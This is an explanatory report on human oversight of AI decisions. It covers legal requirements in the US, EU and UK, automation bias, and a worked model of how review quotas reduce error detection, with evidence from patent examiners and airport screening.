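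California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Time is not a separate condition, though Colorado's rules mention it directly. A reviewer with ten seconds per case would probably fail the requirement to analyse the information, but California would have to infer this from her speed.

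Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to automation bias by name. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum workload, though a regulator could interpret "support" to include enough time.

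Knowing about automation bias probably protects reviewers less than having enough time, since explaining omission errors to Skitka's students did not reduce how many they made. The EU duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

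In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", but sets no minimum review time. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warns in its guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system will also agree with it nearly all the time.

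### Time, evidence or a cap

Lawmakers can require adequate time, require evidence of a real review, or cap the number of items a reviewer handles, as American law does for Pap smears. A company would need different records to prove it had met each requirement.

| Requirement | Useful records | What they leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate time | Time spent on each item, and the time careful reviewers need for similar ones | Whether the reviewer used the time to check |
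| Real review | Evidence she opened, her judgment before seeing the output, her written reasons | Whether she would notice the machine's mistakes |
| Volume cap | Items finished and hours worked | Whether the cap is low enough |

Time records are better evidence that a proper review didn't happen than that one did. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial ruled out a proper review, but a ten-minute record could mean that a reviewer opened the file and walked away. To decide how much time is necessary, a company also needs a benchmark. It could give several reviewers the same sample, seeded with errors and with no target to meet, and measure the time taken by those who find most of the errors.

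Evidence of a real review is more informative, but a reviewer can produce some of it without checking much. She can open every document without taking it in, as some students did in the space-capsule simulation, then tick a box and paste in standard reasons. A judgment she records before seeing the output is much better evidence, because she can't have copied it from the machine. But this requires her to assess every item herself, which the company may have bought the software to avoid.

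A cap is the easiest rule to audit because an inspector needs only a count and a timesheet. It suits slides, which are fairly uniform. Job applications range from a one-page form to a portfolio of work, so a single cap would be too strict for some employers and far too loose for others.

### How a company with a quota could comply on paper

Suppose a recruiter must decide on 120 candidates in seven working hours, an average of 3.5 minutes each. Her employer's written policy allows her to take as long as she needs. She has expertise, training and the authority to override the AI score, and the logs show that she opened every résumé. If the employer can persuade the attorney general that 3.5 minutes is enough for a résumé, it has evidence of time, authority, expertise and independent analysis.

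The average could hide a very uneven review. If she spends 15 minutes on each of the 20 highest-scoring candidates, she uses five hours and has 72 seconds left for each of the other 100. Most of the people she rejects will probably be among those 100. The score has then determined who gets a proper review, even if she never consciously follows it. To detect this, an investigator would need to see how long she spent on each rejected candidate, sorted by score.

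Overrides are also easy to produce. Colorado counts a decision against the output as evidence, so an employer might want some on record. A recruiter could supply them by occasionally choosing a candidate with a slightly lower score, without reading either application closely. Her decisions would look more independent, but if the tool is usually right, arbitrary overrides would make them worse.

An investigator should also ask what happens to a recruiter who finishes only 80 candidates. If she loses a bonus or gets a warning, the policy that lets her take as long as she needs means little. So performance reviews and bonus rules would be as relevant as the logs, and they are harder to alter afterwards because the recruiters have seen them.

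Payroll records allow a simpler check. If a company decides on 30,000 applications a year and says its recruiters spend ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours. Two full-time recruiters work perhaps 3,400 hours a year between them, so if the company employs only two, the claim can't be true.

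## What a review quota does to error detection: a worked calculation

A law can require enough time for a review, but someone still has to work out how much checking a reviewer can do in a given time. A simple model shows how the catch rate might change as a quota rises. Every number in it is an assumption, chosen to suit items that take a minute or two to check, such as insurance claims or short letters.

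A checker works 23,400 seconds a day (6.5 hours) and has to finish N items. Opening, recording and closing each item takes 20 seconds. She spends the remaining t seconds per item looking for a mistake by the AI, which is wrong on 3% of items:

t = 23,400 ÷ N − 20

catch rate = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/60))

The 0.9 means that she misses one error in ten however long she looks, perhaps because the evidence isn't in the file. The exponential part means that in each minute of looking she finds about 63% of the findable errors that remain. Lijo traces this curve to Koopman's search theory of 1946, where it describes someone who looks steadily without knowing where the target is. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the same curve in a theoretical model of tasks that queue for human attention. Its version also includes a share of errors that no review can remove.

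| Items a day | Seconds to look at each | Catch rate | Errors caught a day | Errors escaped a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 87% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 97 | 72% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 38.5 | 43% | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 800 | 9.25 | 13% | 3.1 | 20.9 |

Doubling the quota from 200 to 400 doubles the number of AI errors in her queue but roughly quadruples the number that escape.

An employer might not notice, because it sees the errors she corrects and few of those she misses. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, makes this point with a similar model. When reviewers' time is fixed, undetected errors grow with volume, but institutions respond only to the errors they observe. In the table, she corrects slightly more errors at 800 items a day than at 100, but misses more than 50 times as many. Her corrections peak at about 370 items a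 day, then fall as the queue grows because she is so rushed.

### A better AI and a bigger quota

Suppose a new version of the AI makes half as many errors, and the employer doubles the quota from 200 to 400 items a day. The share of items that leave her desk with an error barely changes, from 0.84% to 0.86%, so the employer gets twice the output at almost the same quality for the customer. The number of escaped errors a day doubles, from 1.7 to 3.4, because she reviews twice as many items. If the quota had stayed at 200, the error rate would have fallen to 0.42%.

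This could be a fair trade-off. Lijo's well-informed checker chooses a similar one, spending less time on each draft as the AI improves and letting through the same share of errors. But it leaves a weaker check in place. If the AI's error rate went back to 3% on some new kind of item, 1.7% of items would still contain an error after review, twice the original rate. The calculation also leaves out the prevalence effect, which would probably lower the catch rate further as errors became rarer.

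### The price of disagreeing

The calculation so far assumes that correcting the AI takes no longer than accepting its output. An override might instead take five extra minutes, for a written reason and a phone call. At 200 items a day, each item gets 117 seconds, so one override would use the time meant for about 2.6 other items. At 400 items a day it would use the time for about five, and at 800 for about ten.

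If she made up this time by working a little faster on everything, her catch rate at 200 items would fall only from 72% to 70%. The incentive is a larger problem, because whenever she finds something doubtful, she can either accept it and stay on schedule or override it and fall behind. A quota that counts finished items therefore penalises her for finding errors, which is her job as a checker.

### Patent examiners with half the time

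Such a quota can affect reviewers even when they have no machine to rely on, as it does at the US patent office. The office expects examiners to decide applications faster as they are promoted. In artificial intelligence, an examiner has 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 and 23.4 hours at grade 14.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study the effect of review time. They examined more than a million applications decided by about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012. As an examiner's allotted time roughly halved, her grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how they adjusted for experience. Examiners also seemed to search less for earlier inventions. Fewer of their rejections were for obviousness, the ground that takes the most work to establish.

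Hurried examiners granted more applications, though time pressure could instead have increased mistakes in both directions. An examiner who can't state a reason to reject an application must grant it, and writing a notice of allowance takes less time than writing even a weak rejection. A checker who can accept the AI's output with one click is in much the same position.

Promotions also bring higher pay, and the last two bring less supervision, but neither explains the pattern well. Grant rates rose at the earlier promotions too, where supervision did not formally change. Within a grade, examiners' pay kept rising, but their grant rates eventually fell, then jumped again at the next promotion. Supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight, so the study can't rule out that explanation entirely.

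It is harder to show that the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by grade 14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to win approval in both places than those granted by grade 7 examiners. That suggests the extra patents were weaker, though foreign decisions are an imperfect standard.

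The researchers estimate that giving every examiner a grade 7 examiner's hours would lower the overall grant rate from 68% by about 14 points. A rough calculation from their figures implies that examiners reject about 46% of applications at grade 7 and 27% at grade 14, a fall of two-fifths. The model's catch rate also falls by two-fifths when the quota doubles from 200 to 400. The match is partly luck, because the researchers' lower estimate implies a fall of only about a quarter. The comparison is also limited because examining a patent takes many hours. Still, an effect of the size the model assumes has at least one real precedent.

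The incentives have persisted since the study. Auditors working for Congress held six focus groups with nearly 50 patent examiners for GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025). The examiners said they put output before quality, and that the office pays bonuses for output but not for quality. Some worked unpaid hours to reach their targets, so the employer's records may omit some of the time needed to meet a quota.

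*The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (USPTO, 2025) describes new performance rules for examiners. Output and quality now each count for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%. The output needed for a "fully successful" rating rose from 95% of the target to 100%. Supervisors must now review at least four of each examiner's decisions in depth every quarter, up from two.

The two measures have equal weight but aren't equally informative, because the office counts all of an examiner's output and reviews only a small sample in depth. If she makes a clear error in one decision in ten, eight reviews a year would find none 43% of the time, and 16 would find none 19% of the time. The office has added a shorter review of every first decision by senior examiners, which should help. GAO also found that supervisors didn't have to choose work for review at random and could leave some errors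 out of an examiner's evaluation.

### Skimming everything or checking half

At 800 items a day, the checker in the model has about nine seconds to look at each item and catches 13% of errors. If she ignored a random 400 and divided her time among the rest, she would catch 43% of the errors in the half she checked, or 21% of all errors. This works only because she saves 20 seconds of handling on every item she ignores. If she still had to open and record all 800, she would catch 12% of all errors by checking half, slightly less than by skimming everything.

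In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants in four small workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops explored how people experienced the task and did not test which approach catches more errors.

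Choosing the riskiest items should do better than choosing at random. If the riskier half of the 800 contained 80% of the errors, checking only that half would catch 34% of all errors. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the most efficient reviewer ignores items below a certain risk and spends more time on those that look riskier. The cut-off rises as the queue gets busier, because each minute of checking delays more work. In one example, riskier work lengthens the queue and raises the cut-off from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer therefore skips more items when more of them need checking, even without any lapse of attention or misplaced trust.

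A risk score can also miss the errors that matter. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food benefits in which an AI flags cases for people to correct. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining the flags with ordinary review. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, those numbers rose to 21 and 27. Reviewing only flagged cases still did worse because the AI couldn't detect some types of error. This is a simulation rather than a trial, but it supports keeping some time for a random sample of unflagged items.

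### How much depends on the curve

The exponential curve is convenient, but real checking could follow a different one. Detection might start slowly, as when a lawyer has to read a contract for a while before she can find anything wrong with it. It might also start quickly, if some errors are obvious at a glance and the rest take a long time to find. Squaring t/60 in the formula gives a slow start, and taking its square root gives a quick one.

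| Items a day | Original curve | Slow start | Quick start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 90% | 76% |
| 200 | 72% | 83% | 65% |
| 400 | 43% | 30% | 50% |
| 800 | 13% | 2% | 29% |

All three assume that more time helps, so the catch rate always falls as the quota rises, but the size of the fall varies widely. Going from 200 items to 400 lowers the catch rate by 15 percentage points with a quick start and by 53 with a slow one. The advice about 800 items can also reverse, because with a quick start, skimming everything catches 29% of errors and checking a random half catches 25%. The result for the better AI doesn't always hold either. With a slow start, halving the AI's errors and doubling the quota would double the share of items that leave with an error, from 0.5% to 1%.

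Checkers also work at different speeds. Suppose one is twice as fast as the checker in the model, so 30 replaces 60 in the formula, and another is slower, so 90 replaces it. When the quota rises from 200 to 400, the fast checker's catch rate falls from 86% to 65% and the slow checker's falls from 59% to 31%. Basing the quota on their average would hide how little the slow checker was catching.

The checker may also waste some of her looking time by daydreaming or reading without taking anything in, as some students did in the space-capsule simulation. If she wastes half of it, she catches 50% of errors at 200 items instead of 72%.

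The model also leaves out boredom. At 100 items a day, the reviewer encounters an AI error only about once every two hours, so she might stop paying attention. If boredom reduced the maximum share of errors she could find from 90% to 74%, cutting the quota from 200 to 100 would gain nothing.

Patent officials told GAO that giving examiners more time brings diminishing returns. The office increased examination time by about 9% on average after a 2019 review but has not evaluated whether its efforts improved quality. In the model, 9% more time would raise the catch rate by less than one percentage point at 100 items, by three at 200 and by four at 400. Extra time could therefore help much more in an office with a heavy workload than in one with a light workload.

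### Caps, hours and credit for overrides

A workload cap is the simplest remedy to calculate. With the original curve, a cap of 212 items a day keeps the catch rate at 70% or more, and a cap of 154 keeps it at 80%. If the employer has a fixed amount of work, it must hire more people to stay under a cap. Here is the effect of dividing 800 items among more checkers:

| Checkers | Items each | Total errors escaped a day | Errors prevented by each added checker |
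|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 20.9 | |
| 2 | 400 | 13.8 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 200 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The right cap depends on how serious an escaped error is. The second checker is worth hiring if an error takes more than about 55 minutes of work to put right, but going from four checkers to eight is worthwhile only if it takes more than about seven hours. An insurer that paid for its checkers but not for the harm to patients would hire too few. The Pap smear experiments support slower work, but they compared working speeds and did not test a cap.

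An employer could instead set a target in hours, asking for 6.5 hours of careful review however many items that covers. Overriding the AI would then not put the checker behind, and she couldn't meet the target sooner by rushing. She might also work slowly, so the employer would still need to measure how many errors she catches. In the flight simulation, students made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, which gives this approach some indirect support.

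A target expressed in hours can still be a quota. The patent office credits examiners with a set number of hours for each completed piece of work. In its example, an examiner who earns 72.7 credited hours in 69 hours of work scores 105%. She can raise that score by finishing each piece faster, just as she could if the office counted applications.

If an employer keeps a quota, it could give credit for the extra time that overrides take. At 200 items a day, an override would count as about 3.6 items, one for the item itself and 2.6 for the extra five minutes. The patent office similarly gives examiners an extra hour for interviewing an applicant. For other difficult cases, examiners have to ask their supervisors for more time, and one told GAO that asking was "a cardinal sin". If the credit were automatic, reviewers wouldn't have to ask.

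Generous credit for overrides could encourage unnecessary ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that grades teaching videos, experts disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct outputs. At that rate, a checker with 200 items would override about 19 correct ones while catching about four errors. The employer should therefore credit only the time an override takes and have someone re-examine a sample.

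### A first judgment and time away

Checkers could record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Kunar's experiment, which delayed the software's marks, gives this some support. The experts in *EduPanel*, who were not working to a quota, changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted AI error. They also changed only 17% of their ratings where the AI was right, though many of those may not have needed changing.

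Under a quota, this remedy leaves less time to check each item. If recording a first judgment takes ten seconds, the catch rate in the model falls by three points at 200 items and by nine at 400, before counting any benefit. Forming a proper judgment could take much longer than recording one. A hurried checker might enter a guess, which would satisfy the procedure but do little to protect her against the AI's mistakes.

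Rotation between tasks is meant to reduce fatigue, which the model leaves out. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. The fall was 2% at first and then grew faster. Breaks generally help in tasks that need sustained attention. But if the checker in the model took ten minutes off every hour and still had to finish 200 items, she would have less time for each, and her catch rate would fall from 72% to 65%. The breaks would therefore lower her catch rate unless better concentration made up those seven percentage points or the employer lowered the quota.

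### Seeded errors

Seeded errors would let an employer replace the model's assumptions with measurements. Airports already use seeded errors. Their software projects images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%. The screener finds out immediately whether a suspected item was one of the planted images.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. The planted images therefore measure a skill that matters, but they overstate it, because screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted ones.

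Planted items can be too easy to spot if they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that threats lying at an odd angle to the other items were easier to detect. Such threats appeared in nearly one image in six. The researchers estimate that without them, the share of planted items that screeners miss would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. An employer checking an AI could reduce the problem by planting real mistakes that the AI made earlier and a second expert found.

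The catch rate also depends on the size of the errors. The experts in EduPanel caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. A company could therefore inflate its reported catch rate by planting only blatant errors.

To compare two quotas, the employer needs this many seeded errors under each:

seeded errors = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

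Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 72% to 43% takes about 42 seeded errors under each quota. If 1% of items were seeded, one checker would see that many in 21 days at 200 items a day and in 11 days at 400. Detecting a fall from 72% to 62% would take about 340 under each quota. A test with several checkers would need somewhat more, because results from the same person tend to be similar. Each checker should work under both quotas, in random order, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison.

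Judging an individual takes much more data than judging a quota. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. At two seeded errors a day, a checker would need about five months to see 214.

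Seeding also makes errors more common and gives checkers feedback, both of which might improve the catch rate directly. But screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no planted item. Occasional covert tests with real items help to counter that. To find out whether spare time makes checkers less attentive, an employer could add a third condition to its test, with 100 items a day. If the catch rate was no higher than at 200, lowering the quota further would waste money that the employer could spend on better evidence for each item or on a second reader for the riskiest ones.
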